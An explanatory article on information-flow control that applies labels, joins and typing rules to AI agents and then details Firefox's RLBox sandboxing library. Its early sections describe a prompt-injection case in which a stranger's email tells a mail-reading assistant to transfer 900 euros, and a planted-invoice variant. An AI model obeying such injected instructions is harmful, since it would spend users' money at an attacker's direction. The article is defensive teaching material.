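# Static information-flow control as a model for restricting where an AI system's outputs can go

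## What is information-flow control, and what would it control in an AI system?

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security that restricts which data may influence which other data or actions. A compiler or a running system enforces the restrictions. The field grew out of work in the 1970s on military and government computers, which aimed to stop programs from leaking the contents of secret files into less secret ones. Ordinary access control doesn't solve this problem, because it restricts who may open a file but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a tax program downloaded from a vendor. The program must read the user's finances to fill in the return, and it must send billing details back to the vendor. File permissions can't guarantee that the billing message contains nothing from the tax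 return.

Researchers have lately begun to apply the same methods to AI assistants that act on a user's behalf.

### An assistant that reads mail and sends money

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can read the mailbox, and it can also send money because the user sometimes has it pay bills. One message from a stranger includes an instruction to transfer 900 euros to a certain account before doing anything else. If the assistant obeys, the user loses the money, even though neither the bank's software nor the mail server is faulty.

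Such an assistant is an agent, which is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the model's tool calls. A tool is a function such as `read_emails` or `send_money`, and a tool call is a request to run one with particular arguments. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop as follows. The program passes the model a text, called its context, that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call in a format that the program can parse. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and passes the whole context to the model again. By the second pass through the loop in our case, the context holds the user's request and the stranger's sentence in a single string, and nothing guarantees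 that the model will treat only the user's words as instructions.

This is prompt injection, in which text in data the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which attackers used it to reach private code repositories. The paper separately lists a related attack in which the planted data contains no instructions. For example, the stranger might send a plausible invoice with the wrong account number, and the agent might pay it. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none in that invoice. Information-flow control handles both attacks in the same way because its rules depend on where the data came from.

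*AgentDojo* (2024) is a common benchmark for defences. It is a simulated environment with 97 realistic tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, and 629 security test cases in which tools return data containing an attacker's instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that fixed checks on the environment's final state, such as whether money has moved, determine whether an attack succeeded. It puts the number of task and attack combinations at over 900.

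Most existing defences either train the model to resist injected instructions or filter its inputs and outputs. Costa and colleagues point out that these lower the chance of a successful attack without ruling one out. A firm rule is better placed in the loop, because the model only outputs a request for a payment and the surrounding program makes the payment. In information-flow control, `read_emails` is a source, a place where labelled data enters, and `send_money` is a sink, an operation that must not receive data with certain labels. The program can check the labels just before it runs the tool.

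### Labels, their order and the join

A label marks how secret or trustworthy a piece of data is. The simplest useful scheme has two labels for secrecy, public (L, for "low") and secret (H, for "high"), and two for trust, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Data labeled U is also called tainted.

The labels are ordered by where data may flow, and A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. A secret file may include public facts, so L ⊑ H, and a scratchpad of untrusted text may include trusted facts, so T ⊑ U. Untrusted ranks above trusted because higher labels are more restrictive, and fewer operations may depend on untrusted data.

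Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* showed that the order on labels must follow certain rules. Every label must be able to flow to itself, because the statement `a := a` is harmless. The order must also be transitive. If data may move from A to B and from B to C, it must be allowed to move from A to C, because otherwise the policy would forbid in one step what it allows in two. If two labels may each flow to the other, one of them is redundant, because they are the same label for practical purposes.

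Most data in a program comes from several inputs, so the model needs a way to combine their labels. The join, written A ⊔ B, is the label of anything computed from data labelled A and data labelled B. Denning derives its properties from small programs. If a policy allowed `c := a + b` but not `c := a`, anyone could get round the prohibition by running the first statement with b set to 0, so the join must be at least as restrictive as each input's label. If a and b may each flow to c, a program can copy them into two variables with c's label and multiply those, so their combination must be allowed to flow to c as well. The join is therefore the least restrictive label above both input labels. A finite set of labels with such an order, a join for every pair and a lowest element for constants is a lattice.

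Combining the two pairs of labels gives a lattice of four points, in which data may only move upwards:

```
              untrusted, secret
               (U, H)
              /            \
 untrusted, public      trusted, secret
     (U, L)                 (T, H)
              \            /
               (T, L)
              trusted, public
```

Take a reply that the assistant drafts from two inputs. The stranger's email is untrusted and, since the stranger already knows what it says, public: (U, L). The user's bank balance comes from the bank's own interface and is trusted and secret: (T, H). The join works on each half separately:

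(U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U ⊔ T, L ⊔ H) = (U, H)

The draft's label is at the top of the lattice. The assistant cannot send the draft to the stranger, because it may reveal the balance, and cannot use it to determine a payment, because the stranger may have influenced it. The assistant can still show it to the user.

Real policies often need finer labels. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that are sets of people. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cleo may read a text derived from both. The join of two reader labels is therefore the intersection of the sets. An integrity label lists everyone who may have written to the data, so the join of two integrity labels is the union.

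The basic scheme of Costa and colleagues applies the same join to language models. Nobody can say precisely which words in a context shaped a given output, so the scheme cautiously labels the output with the join of the labels on everything the model received. Once the stranger's email is in the context, the model's next tool call is labeled untrusted, even if the email had no effect on the call.

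### Two kinds of harm and two kinds of flow

Integrity concerns who may have influenced data, and confidentiality concerns who may learn it. The mathematics is nearly identical, with T ⊑ U in place of L ⊑ H, but a system can fail at one while succeeding at the other. An attacker who tricks an assistant into paying a stranger 900 euros violates integrity, but the payment need not reveal any secret. If a user mistypes an address and the assistant sends a bank statement there, it leaks a secret without any attacker's influence.

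Costa and colleagues use two policies. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. On its own, the second policy does not stop prompt injection, since injected text can still cause the system to send a message, but it limits what the message can contain.

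Data labeled as trusted can still be incorrect. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, observe that a system can damage integrity without any outside contact, by computing something wrongly. A model working only from trusted text can still misread the request and pay the wrong bill, and no flow rule will catch the mistake.

The other distinction concerns how the influence travels. In an explicit flow, a program copies data or computes with it:

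```
balance = read_balance()          # secret
greeting = "Hello, "              # public
message = greeting + balance      # explicit flow
send_email(stranger, message)
```

In an implicit flow, the program reveals data through the branch or action it takes:

```
rich = 0                          # public
if balance > 10000:               # the test reads a secret
    rich = 1                      # implicit flow
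send_email(stranger, rich)
```

The second program never copies the balance, but the stranger still learns whether it exceeds 10,000. This happens even when the program skips the third line, because the stranger can infer from a 0 that the balance is 10,000 or less. Denning thought the subject was difficult mainly because the operations that cause a flow may never run.

A loop can turn a one-bit leak into a much larger one. In one of Smith's short programs, an array starts out full of zeros and the program writes a 1 at the position given by the secret. It then walks through the array and, on finding the 1, stores its current position in a public variable. That variable ends up holding the whole secret, although the program never assigned the secret to it directly.

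Implicit flows also damage integrity, and they are the usual case in an agent. If the stranger's email leads the model to call `send_money` with a payee and amount that the user supplied last week, the decision to make the call is untrusted even though every argument is trusted.

### Two typing rules

A compiler can check for both kinds of flow much as it checks types. Just as an ordinary type system rejects a program that adds a number to a file, a security type system gives each variable a label and rejects a program that lets data flow down the lattice. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) presented such a check for compilers, and *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine) later recast it as a formal type system.

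To track implicit flows, the compiler uses an extra label called the program-counter label, written pc. A machine's program counter records which instruction comes next, and pc is the join of the labels of all the tests that decided whether the program would reach the current line of code. The label starts at the bottom of the lattice. In the rules below, the compiler may conclude the part below the horizontal line only if the part above it holds, and "pc ⊢ c" means that command c is safe to run under the label pc.

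```
   label(e) ⊔ pc  ⊑  label(x)
  -----------------------------            (assignment)
          pc ⊢ x := e


   pc ⊔ label(e) ⊢ c1      pc ⊔ label(e) ⊢ c2
  ---------------------------------------------   (conditional)
         pc ⊢ if e then c1 else c2
```

The assignment rule compares the destination's label with the label of the value and with the program-counter label, pc, which is the label of the circumstances in which the program makes the assignment. The conditional rule raises pc inside the branches to include the label of the test. Volpano and colleagues carry the same information by giving each command a type that records the lowest level among the variables it assigns to. Sabelfeld and Myers present an equivalent system that writes pc explicitly.

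Volpano and colleagues test their rules on this statement, where x is either 0 or 1:

```
if x = 1 then y := 1 else y := 0
```

If x and y are both secret, each has label H. At the start, pc = L. The test involves x, labelled H, and the constant 1, labelled L, so its label is H. Inside the branches, pc is L ⊔ H = H. In `y := 1`, the value has label L, and combining that with pc gives L ⊔ H = H. The rule requires H ⊑ label(y), which holds because label(y) is H. The other branch passes the same check, so the compiler accepts the program.

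Now let x be secret and y public. The steps are the same as before until the last, which requires H ⊑ L. This is false, so the compiler rejects the program. The rejection is correct because the statement copies x into y, even though each branch assigns only a constant.

The same calculation applies to the mail assistant. Let x, labeled U, record whether the stranger's email contains the word "urgent", and let y be a trusted flag that triggers a payment. The rule then requires U ⊑ T, which does not hold, so the compiler rejects the program.

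These rules are conservative and reject some secure programs. Denning and Denning show that no procedure can reject every insecure program and accept every secure one, because it could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary computation halts, which is impossible. Their check examines all the flows specified in a program's text, including those that can never occur. For example, it would reject a program with a forbidden assignment nested inside the tests "x is 0" and "x is not 0", even though no run could reach that assignment.

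### Noninterference

A type system is only as good as the property it establishes. Here the property is noninterference: changing restricted inputs changes nothing that an observer outside the restriction can see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, first stated it for systems with several users. Take any sequence of commands w, and let P(w) be the same sequence with all the commands of one group of users deleted. The group does not interfere with a user u if, for every w,

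⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦P(w)⟧ᵤ

where ⟦w⟧ᵤ is what u sees after the system has run w. Translated to the mail assistant, the test is to delete every message that strangers have sent and compare the payments. If they differ, the strangers have interfered.

For a single program the usual version compares two runs. Let μ and ν be two states of the computer's memory, and write μ ∼ ν if they agree on every public variable, whatever their secret variables contain. A program c is noninterfering if, whenever it terminates from both states,

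μ ∼ ν  ⟹  c(μ) ∼ c(ν)

where c(μ) is the memory after running c from μ. Someone who looks only at the public results can then conclude nothing about the secret inputs. For integrity, "public" becomes "trusted" and "secret" becomes "untrusted".

Volpano and colleagues proved that every program their type system accepts has this property. The proof relies mainly on two facts. An expression typed as public reads only public variables, so it has the same value in both runs. A command that the rules allow inside a secret test writes only to secret variables, so the two memories still agree on public variables whichever branch each run takes.

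The theorem has gaps that matter in practice. It doesn't cover programs that fail to terminate. Smith gives a one-line loop that runs forever exactly when a secret is not zero, so anyone watching learns something about the secret. Running time can leak information in the same way. The theorem also assumes that a program started twice from the same memory behaves the same way both times. Volpano and colleagues note that adding a random-number generator breaks this assumption, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Some later work therefore uses probabilistic noninterference, which compares the probabilities of the public results.

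### Checking before the run and during it

Static enforcement checks the program text before it runs, while dynamic enforcement attaches labels to values and checks them as the program executes. For implicit flows, static enforcement is often more precise, even though dynamic enforcement works with actual values. This is because noninterference is defined by comparing different possible runs, and a run-time monitor observes only one of them.

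In the program that sets `rich` to 1 if the balance is high, a monitor can detect the public assignment under a secret test and stop the program. When the balance is low, there is no assignment to check, but the stranger still receives a 0, which reveals that the balance is low. The monitor can close this gap by treating everything after the test as secret. Sabelfeld and Myers call the result label creep, in which labels only ever rise, until the system marks most of its results as too sensitive for their intended use. A compiler avoids this here because it can inspect both branches. Once it confirms that neither writes to a public variable, it can safely lower pc after the conditional.

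Label creep can be avoided at run time. Denning describes a machine designed by Fenton in which each variable keeps a fixed label and the hardware skips any forbidden assignment. In our example, `rich` would then stay at 0 whatever the balance, and the stranger would learn nothing. The drawback is that the program silently departs from what its author wrote.

Static checking has the opposite weakness, in that it needs the program and the policy in advance. Sabelfeld and Myers concede that this is unrealistic for large systems, where file permissions can change while a program is running. Agents make the problem worse. A compiler can examine the loop that calls the model, but the model produces the tool calls one at a time during the run, and whether an email came from a colleague or a stranger is known only once it arrives. Costa and colleagues therefore track labels at run time and accept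 a weaker guarantee than noninterference. Their guarantee covers explicit flows but not what an observer could infer from the order of the tool calls. They judge full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

### Endorsement and declassification

Useful programs have to break noninterference. A login page must show a visitor whether the password was right, which depends on a secret. An encrypted message depends on its contents, but people encrypt it so they can send it over a public network. An assistant asked to pay this morning's invoice must take the amount from an email that somebody else wrote.

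Each case requires deliberately relabelling data. Declassification relabels secret data as public, and endorsement relabels untrusted data as trusted. The login page declassifies one bit. The assistant has to endorse the amount on the invoice, perhaps after code has checked that the amount is a number below some limit and that the payee is already in the user's address book.

These exceptions make it harder to prove what the analysis guarantees. Volpano and colleagues discuss an operator called `trust`, which other researchers had proposed for turning an untrusted value into a trusted one. They write that it seems useful, but that adding it to the language rules out their soundness theorem, and they find it hard to say what the remaining analysis guarantees. Later work on robust declassification, which Sabelfeld and Myers credit to Zdancewic and Myers, gives a partial answer. It requires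 that an attacker who can tamper with a system learn no more than one who only watches it. A login page may then reveal whether a password guess was right, but an attacker must not be able to trick it into revealing anything else.

A flow system can always confine the exceptions to marked places. The code that performs an endorsement, called a validator, checks a tainted value and returns an untainted one. If the rules hold everywhere else, a reviewer who wants to know how a stranger's email could cause a payment has to read only the validators. RLBox, a C++ library that Firefox uses to contain untrusted code, relies on this arrangement. Typing rules can't determine whether a validator checks enough. For example, a validator that only limits invoices to 1,000 euros would let through the stranger's invoice for 900.

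## How does RLBox make a C++ compiler reject unvalidated data?

RLBox lets a program run third-party code in a sandbox, where that code can read and write only a region of memory reserved for it. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) describe building it in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*. Firefox relies on dozens of third-party libraries to decode images, sound, video and fonts. Nearly all of them are written in C, where a small memory error can let an attacker use a malicious file to take control of the whole program.

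Firefox has shipped with RLBox since 2020, according to RLBox's *Overview*. Searchfox's *RLBox sandboxing*, a page in Firefox's source code, lists six libraries that the browser now isolates: graphite and woff2 for fonts, ogg for media files, hunspell for spell-checking, expat for XML and soundtouch for audio. The best-documented example is a different library, the JPEG decoder libjpeg, which Narayan and colleagues isolated in a research version of Firefox.

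### What a sandboxed decoder can still do

Suppose a malicious image exploits a bug in libjpeg and gives an attacker control of the library. The sandbox stops libjpeg from touching Firefox's memory, but Firefox's own code runs outside the sandbox and acts on the numbers and addresses that libjpeg gives it. If libjpeg returns a row number far beyond the bottom of the image, and Firefox writes a row of pixels at the corresponding address, Firefox corrupts its own memory. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker with few privileges tricks a program with more privileges into misusing them.

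The function `fill_input_buffer` is a good place to see the problem. It is a callback, a function in the application that a library calls. When libjpeg runs out of image data, it calls this function, and Firefox saves the bytes that libjpeg hasn't used yet and supplies new ones. Here is a simplified version with shortened names:

```
void fill_input_buffer(jpeg_info* info) {     // libjpeg supplies info
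    jpeg_source* src = info->src;             // A
    Decoder* decoder = info->client_data;     // B
    src->next_input_byte = new_buffer;        // C
    ...
    memmove(decoder->spare_end(),             // D: where to copy to,
            src->next_input_byte,             //    where to copy from,
            src->bytes_in_buffer);            //    how many bytes
}
```

The asterisks mark pointers, which are memory addresses, and an arrow reads or writes a field of the object at that address. If libjpeg is malicious, every lettered line is dangerous:

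- Line A reads from an address that libjpeg chose, which could be anywhere in Firefox's memory.
- Line B fetches a pointer to Firefox's own decoder object, which Firefox had earlier stored in libjpeg's data. libjpeg can replace it with a pointer to a forged object. Firefox finds some of an object's functions through a table whose address is in the object, so the forgery lets the attacker choose what code Firefox runs next.
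- Line C writes to an address that libjpeg chose, so the attacker can overwrite Firefox's data.
- Line D copies bytes into a spare buffer. With a false starting address it copies Firefox's private memory, and Firefox later sends the contents of that buffer to libjpeg. With too large a count it writes past the end of the buffer.

Garfinkel, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *The Road to Less Trusted Code*, list further hazards in the full function. When memory runs out, Firefox writes an error code through another pointer that libjpeg controls. Two threads decoding two images can also receive the same decoder object from libjpeg, and one may free a buffer that the other is still using. Even an honest libjpeg needs special handling, because pointers in a WebAssembly sandbox are 32 bits long and Firefox's are 64. (WebAssembly is a portable code format whose programs can access only their own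 memory.)

The team first tried to add all these checks by hand to the hundreds of Firefox functions that use libjpeg. They kept finding checks they had missed, and the patches became so complicated that they abandoned the attempt and built RLBox.

UT Austin's course exercise *Library Sandboxing* demonstrates the problem on a small scale. Students put a buggy hashing library in a sandbox, which stops a particular input from crashing the program. They then have to find a different input that still crashes the program by making the library return a bad value.

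### A separate type for untrusted values

RLBox marks untrusted data with a C++ template, which is a type with a blank that another type fills in. An integer from libjpeg has the type `tainted<int>` instead of `int`, and a pointer to an integer has the type `tainted<int*>`. A `tainted<int>` contains only an `int`, so it has the same layout in memory as an `int`, and the label doesn't exist at run time. In the current library, the template has a second blank for the kind of sandbox, and the compiler rejects a call that passes data from one kind to another.

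Plain types correspond to the label "trusted" (T) and tainted types to "untrusted" (U). C++ converts a plain number to a tainted one automatically, as T ⊑ U allows, but RLBox provides no automatic conversion back to a plain number.

Data from the sandbox can reach Firefox in three ways, and RLBox taints all of them. Application code cannot call a library function directly and has to go through `invoke_sandbox_function`, which returns a tainted result. Callbacks have to declare their arguments as tainted. Anything the application reads through a tainted pointer is tainted too. For example, Firefox originally read an image's header like this:

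```
int status = jpeg_read_header(&info, TRUE);
```

The ported version is:

```
tainted<int> status =
    sandbox.invoke_sandbox_function(jpeg_read_header, info, TRUE);
```

The 2020 paper and the current library use different names for the main functions:

| Purpose | 2020 paper | Current library |
|---|---|---|
| Call a library function | `sandbox_invoke` | `invoke_sandbox_function` |
| Allocate memory in the sandbox | `sandbox_malloc` | `malloc_in_sandbox` |
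| Let the library call an application function | `sandbox_callback` | `register_callback` |
| Validate a value | `verify`, `copyAndVerify` | `copy_and_verify` |
| Remove the taint without a check | `unsafeUnverified` | `UNSAFE_unverified` |

C++ lets a library define what operators such as `+` mean for its own types, and RLBox uses this to compute joins. Its `+` for `tainted<int>` adds the two integers and declares the result to be a `tainted<int>`, even if only one of them was tainted. The same goes for multiplication, comparison and most other operators. Application code can therefore calculate with untrusted numbers and pass the results back to the library without ever validating them. The compiler objects only when the code tries to use one as a plain value:

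```
tainted<int> rows = ...;          // from libjpeg
tainted<int> next = rows + 1;     // compiles, and next is tainted
int n = rows;                     // error: n must be a plain int
if (rows > 100) { ... }           // error: the comparison is tainted
```

The last error comes from a static assertion, which is a condition that the compiler tests while compiling. An `if` needs a true-or-false value, of type `bool`, so the compiler looks for a way to convert the tainted comparison to one. RLBox defines such a conversion but puts an assertion inside it that fails for everything except pointers. In the source code on Searchfox, Mozilla's code-search site, the error message begins "Implicit conversion to bool is only permitted for pointer types" and includes an instruction to validate the value first.

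RLBox forbids branching on untrusted data, which serves the same purpose as the program-counter label. The typing rules of Volpano and colleagues allow such branching but restrict what the program may do inside the branches. RLBox's ban makes those restrictions unnecessary and is much easier to implement with an ordinary C++ compiler, but programmers have to validate a value before branching on it, even when both branches are harmless.

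The one exception is that code may test whether a tainted pointer is null (points to nothing) and get a plain `bool`. The library then influences which branch Firefox takes. According to a comment in the source code, this is acceptable because code that tests for null is prepared for either result.

RLBox needs extra definitions to handle structs, which are groups of named fields, because C++ did not let a library list the fields' names. Narayan and colleagues wrote a compiler plugin of about 100 lines to generate these definitions. An earlier edition of RLBox's *Overview* tells programmers to write them by hand and warns that the compiler doesn't catch fields that are missing, out of order or of the wrong type.

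### Sending data into the sandbox

Application code may pass plain numbers, tainted values and registered callbacks to a library function, but not ordinary pointers. In the original call to `jpeg_read_header`, the argument `TRUE` can stay unchanged because it is a number, but the compiler rejects `&info` because it is the address of an object in Firefox's memory.

The rule exists partly because libjpeg cannot reach Firefox's memory and so could not use the address. It also keeps the address from attackers. Operating systems load a program's code and data at random places to make attacks harder, and a single leaked pointer can reveal where they are. The rule keeps only addresses confidential, so a number containing any other secret can pass into the sandbox freely.

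To share an object with libjpeg, Firefox has to allocate it in the sandbox:

```
tainted<jpeg_info*> info = sandbox.malloc_in_sandbox<jpeg_info>();
```

Both sides can then use the object, and Firefox accesses it only through a tainted pointer. RLBox doesn't have to copy the whole object back and forth on each call, because Firefox reads individual fields when it needs them.

### Pointers and indexes

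Firefox can safely follow a tainted pointer without a validator because RLBox ensures that it points into the sandbox. When a pointer crosses from libjpeg to Firefox, RLBox converts it to Firefox's format and confines it to sandbox memory. If Firefox adds to a tainted pointer, RLBox checks that the new address is still in the same sandbox. RLBox also checks the addresses that `malloc_in_sandbox` gets from its allocator, because the allocator is inside the sandbox and an attacker may have corrupted it. The code on Searchfox stops the program if the allocator returns an address outside the sandbox.

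These checks make lines A and C of the callback safe. libjpeg can still control where in the sandbox Firefox reads and writes, but it could already read and write all of the sandbox's memory itself.

The rule for indexes follows from the same reasoning, although the two 2020 publications appear to contradict each other about it. Garfinkel and colleagues write that application code cannot use a tainted value as an index into an array. Narayan and colleagues write that RLBox allows array indexing with tainted integers. They have different arrays in mind. If `i` is a `tainted<int>`:

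```
shared[i]      // shared is a tainted pointer: compiles
copied[i]      // copied is a tainted fixed-size array: compiles
messages[i]    // messages is an ordinary array in Firefox: error
```

For `shared[i]`, RLBox checks at run time that the element's address is in the same sandbox, and it treats the element as tainted. It doesn't check the array's bounds, so a bad index can reach another object in the sandbox. Firefox then gets a wrong value but must still treat it as untrusted. For `copied[i]`, the array may be a copy in Firefox's own memory, so RLBox checks that the index is at least zero and less than the array's length.

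The expression `messages[i]` uses C++'s built-in indexing, which has no bounds check and needs a plain integer, so the program has to validate `i` first. In an example from RLBox's earlier documentation, an error code from a library selects one of two messages, "Success" or "Fail". The validator stops the program unless the code is 0 or 1. Without this check, a library that returned 7 would make the program read memory beyond the end of the array.

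### Callbacks

libjpeg needs to call a few Firefox functions, and RLBox limits it to those that Firefox has registered with `register_callback`. The compiler checks the declaration of each one. Its first parameter must refer to the sandbox, its other parameters must be tainted, and it must return either a tainted value or nothing. If a programmer tries to register an ordinary function, the error message includes an example of a corrected declaration.

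RLBox gives libjpeg the address of a trampoline instead of the registered function's real address. The trampoline is a small piece of code that finds the function and calls it.

The types cannot control when libjpeg makes a call, and a call at the wrong moment can be an attack. Firefox's error callback uses `longjmp`, a C function that jumps back to a point saved by an earlier call to `setjmp`. If libjpeg reports an error before Firefox has saved that point, an attacker may be able to control where the jump leads. RLBox lets Firefox unregister a callback it no longer needs, and unregisters it automatically when the variable holding the registration goes out of scope. While a callback is registered, however, it has to be safe whenever libjpeg calls it. In information-flow terms, the decision to call is an implicit flow from the sandbox, which registration limits but does not remove.

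A callback also needs to know which image it is working on. Firefox used to get this from a pointer it stored in libjpeg's data (line B), but the compiler now rejects that because it would put a Firefox address in the sandbox. Narayan and colleagues moved the pointer to thread-local storage, which is Firefox memory that belongs to a single thread. They also put the saved point for `longjmp` there, since they had no portable way to validate one that came back from the sandbox.

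The current version of RLBox has a more general solution called an app pointer. RLBox keeps a table of real pointers and gives the sandboxed library a made-up address that stands for one entry. When the sandboxed library passes that address back, `lookup_app_ptr` finds the real pointer. This prevents an attacker from forging a Firefox object, but a sandboxed library that holds several app pointers could still return the wrong one.

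### Validators

With these pieces in place, Firefox can use the callback safely. The version below is based on the one that Garfinkel and colleagues give, with current function names and some type conversions left out:

```
void fill_input_buffer(rlbox_sandbox& sandbox,
                       tainted<jpeg_info*> info) {
    tainted<jpeg_source*> src = info->src;           // A: automatic
    Decoder* decoder =
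        sandbox.lookup_app_ptr(info->client_data);   // B: table lookup
    src->next_input_byte = new_buffer;               // C: automatic
    ...
    size_t n = src->bytes_in_buffer.copy_and_verify( // D: first validator
        [&](size_t count) {
            if (count > decoder->spare_room()) abort();
            return count;
        });
    auto bytes = src->next_input_byte.copy_and_verify_range(
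        [](auto copy) { return copy; }, n);          // D: second validator
    memmove(decoder->spare_end(), bytes.get(), n);
}
```

Lines A and C have barely changed, but `new_buffer` must now be in the sandbox, where libjpeg can read it. Line D changes more because `memmove` is an ordinary function that accepts only plain values. The programmer has to supply a validator for each value, here as a small unnamed function inside the call to `copy_and_verify`.

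The first validator receives the byte count as a plain number. It stops the program if the spare buffer has too little room, and otherwise returns the count, which is now untainted. The second returns the bytes without checking them, which is acceptable here because Firefox only stores them and later returns them to libjpeg. Firefox does need the bytes to come from the sandbox, and `copy_and_verify_range` has already checked that all n of them do.

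The type of the data determines what a validator receives. For a pointer to a number, it gets a copy of the number. For a pointer to a struct, it gets a copy whose fields are still tainted, so it has to validate each field it uses. RLBox doesn't allow `copy_and_verify` on function pointers or on pointers that don't specify what they point to, because it can't determine what to copy.

A validator may return whatever the programmer likes. RLBox guarantees only that one exists at each place that needs it.

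### Data that changes after the check

`copy_and_verify` copies the value out of the sandbox before the validator runs. If the validator checked the value in place, the library could change it between the check and the use. This is a double fetch bug, in which a program reads the same memory twice but works correctly only if both reads give the same result.

Narayan and colleagues found an example in the loop that writes out the finished rows of an image. In outline, it does this:

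```
while (info.output_scanline < info.output_height) {
    row = pixels + info.output_scanline * info.output_width;
    ...                                       // write one row at row
}
```

Suppose the image has 100 rows of 200 pixels, with one byte per pixel. The test in the first line reads `output_scanline` and gets 99, which is within range. Another thread running in the sandbox then changes the value to 5,000,000. The second line reads `output_scanline` again, and Firefox writes its next row of pixels about a billion bytes past the start of the image.

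RLBox has a method called `freeze` that copies a field into Firefox's memory and, on each later use, checks that the original in the sandbox hasn't changed. Reading the value once, validating it and using only the copy from then on was unmanageable in Firefox, because many functions read and wrote the same fields in turn. Firefox can still write to a frozen field, which updates both the copy and the original, and `unfreeze` lets the library change it again. Freezing slows the program slightly, so programmers choose which fields need it, and the compiler doesn't let Firefox read those fields until the program has frozen them.

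The header file that now defines the tainted types has no `freeze` method. It gives data still in the sandbox its own type, `tainted_volatile`. Comparing such a value with something gives only a "hint", because the value may change a moment later. Assigning the value to an ordinary `tainted` variable makes a copy. The current library also doesn't support multiple threads. In Debian's copy of the Firefox 149 source, *rlbox_sandbox.hpp* won't compile unless the programmer declares that only one thread will use the sandbox. With a single thread, libjpeg can run only when Firefox calls it, but such a call may still change a value that Firefox has already checked.

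### Two ways to write a validator

Narayan and colleagues use the same loop to compare two styles of validator.

A validator can protect what the application needs to be true. Firefox needs `row` to point to a place in the pixel buffer with room for a whole row. The distance from the start of the buffer must therefore satisfy

0 ≤ output_scanline × output_width ≤ buffer size − row size

For the image above, the buffer holds 100 × 200 = 20,000 bytes, so the upper limit for a row's starting offset is 20,000 − 200 = 19,800. Row 99, the last one, starts at 99 × 200 = 19,800 and passes the check, while row 100 would start at 20,000 and fail.

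Alternatively, a validator can check that the library follows its specification. Under libjpeg's specification, `output_scanline` never exceeds the image's height, so the validator checks only that. This approach assumes that Firefox behaves correctly whenever libjpeg does.

Checking a value against the library's documented guarantees is often simpler, because the programmer doesn't have to trace every use of the value. But it doesn't protect against bugs in how Firefox handles valid data. The check also needs a trusted value to compare against. The height in `output_height` comes from the sandbox too, and a malicious libjpeg could raise it along with the row number, so Firefox must validate the height before using it in the check. The condition on the pixel buffer uses sizes that Firefox gets without relying on the sandbox.

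In the UT Austin exercise, students have to write validators of the second kind, which enforce the implicit contract between the program and the library. To work out the hashing library's unwritten contract, they have to compare the range of values the function seems designed to return with the range it can actually return.

### What the compiler checks and what waits until run time

RLBox is mostly a static system, but libjpeg produces addresses and numbers at run time. The compiler can only ensure that the program contains code to check them.

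| Check | When |
|---|---|
| A tainted number doesn't decide a branch or go where plain data belongs | Compile time |
| No ordinary pointer enters the sandbox | Compile time |
| Callbacks declare tainted parameters | Compile time |
| A tainted pointer points into the sandbox | Run time |
| Pointer arithmetic and indexing stay within bounds | Run time |
| The validator accepts the value | Run time |

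If a run-time check fails, the program usually stops. A malicious image can then crash Firefox, but it doesn't gain control of the browser.

### Porting one compile error at a time

Taint tends to spread through a program. Once a function returns a tainted value, the code that uses it no longer compiles, and fixing that code creates errors elsewhere. Firefox's developers could not rewrite everything at once, so RLBox lets them move a library into a sandbox in small steps and run the browser's tests after each one.

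Programmers begin with a sandbox that doesn't isolate anything, called `None` in the RLBox paper and `rlbox_noop_sandbox` in the current RLBox library. It passes every call to the ordinary, unsandboxed library but still taints the results, so programmers can fix the type errors before they deal with the effects of isolation.

Next, programmers replace each direct call with `invoke_sandbox_function` and fix the errors that the compiler reports. The conference slides by Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues show this for a function that sets up a JPEG decoder. When the programmer changes its first libjpeg call, the compiler reports that it expected a `tainted<jpeg_decompress_struct*>`, so the programmer allocates that object in the sandbox. The next error is about a second object, which the first one points to, and the programmer fixes it the same way. The program then multiplies libjpeg's image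 width by the number of colour components and tries to pass the resulting tainted size to `memcpy`, a copying function like `memmove`. The compiler rejects this because it expected a `uint32_t`, a plain 32-bit number, and got a `tainted<uint32_t>`. The programmer adds a validator that compares the size with that of the output buffer, and the function compiles.

RLBox's compiler errors aren't always clear. The UT Austin exercise warns students that they are huge and advises them to work out for themselves which values are tainted at each point.

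A programmer can postpone part of the work by calling `UNSAFE_unverified`, which removes the taint without any check. Narayan and colleagues used this when an object appeared throughout a long function. They added a line at the top that gave the object's old name to an unchecked version of it, so the rest of the function compiled as before. They then moved the line down one statement at a time. Statements above the line could no longer use the unchecked version and had to handle the tainted one. Once the line reached the bottom, they could delete it.

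The last step is to turn on isolation. The RLBox paper describes first switching to a version of the sandbox that loads libjpeg separately, so that any overlooked direct call would fail to build, and then selecting a sandbox that confines the library's memory. Some bugs appear only with one kind of sandbox. According to Mozilla's page on RLBox, each WebAssembly sandbox has its own copy of a library's global variables, but all non-isolating sandboxes share one set. Code that stores a callback in a global variable can therefore work in one configuration and fail in the other.

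Some unchecked values are harmless and can stay in the finished program. Narayan and colleagues pass decoded pixels straight from the sandbox to the screen, because any bytes make a valid picture and copying them would take time. The current library provides a separate function for such cases, `unverified_safe_because`, which requires the programmer to give a reason. The function discards the reason and calls `UNSAFE_unverified`, so the text is only for human reviewers.

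## How strong is RLBox's guarantee, and what did it cost?

RLBox guarantees only that Firefox cannot use a sandboxed library's data as plain data unless the data passes an automatic check or a validator, or a programmer explicitly skips the check. How much protection this gives depends on the validators and the sandbox, and the compiler can't check that either is sound. RLBox's overhead is easier to measure than its protection.

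### Speed and memory

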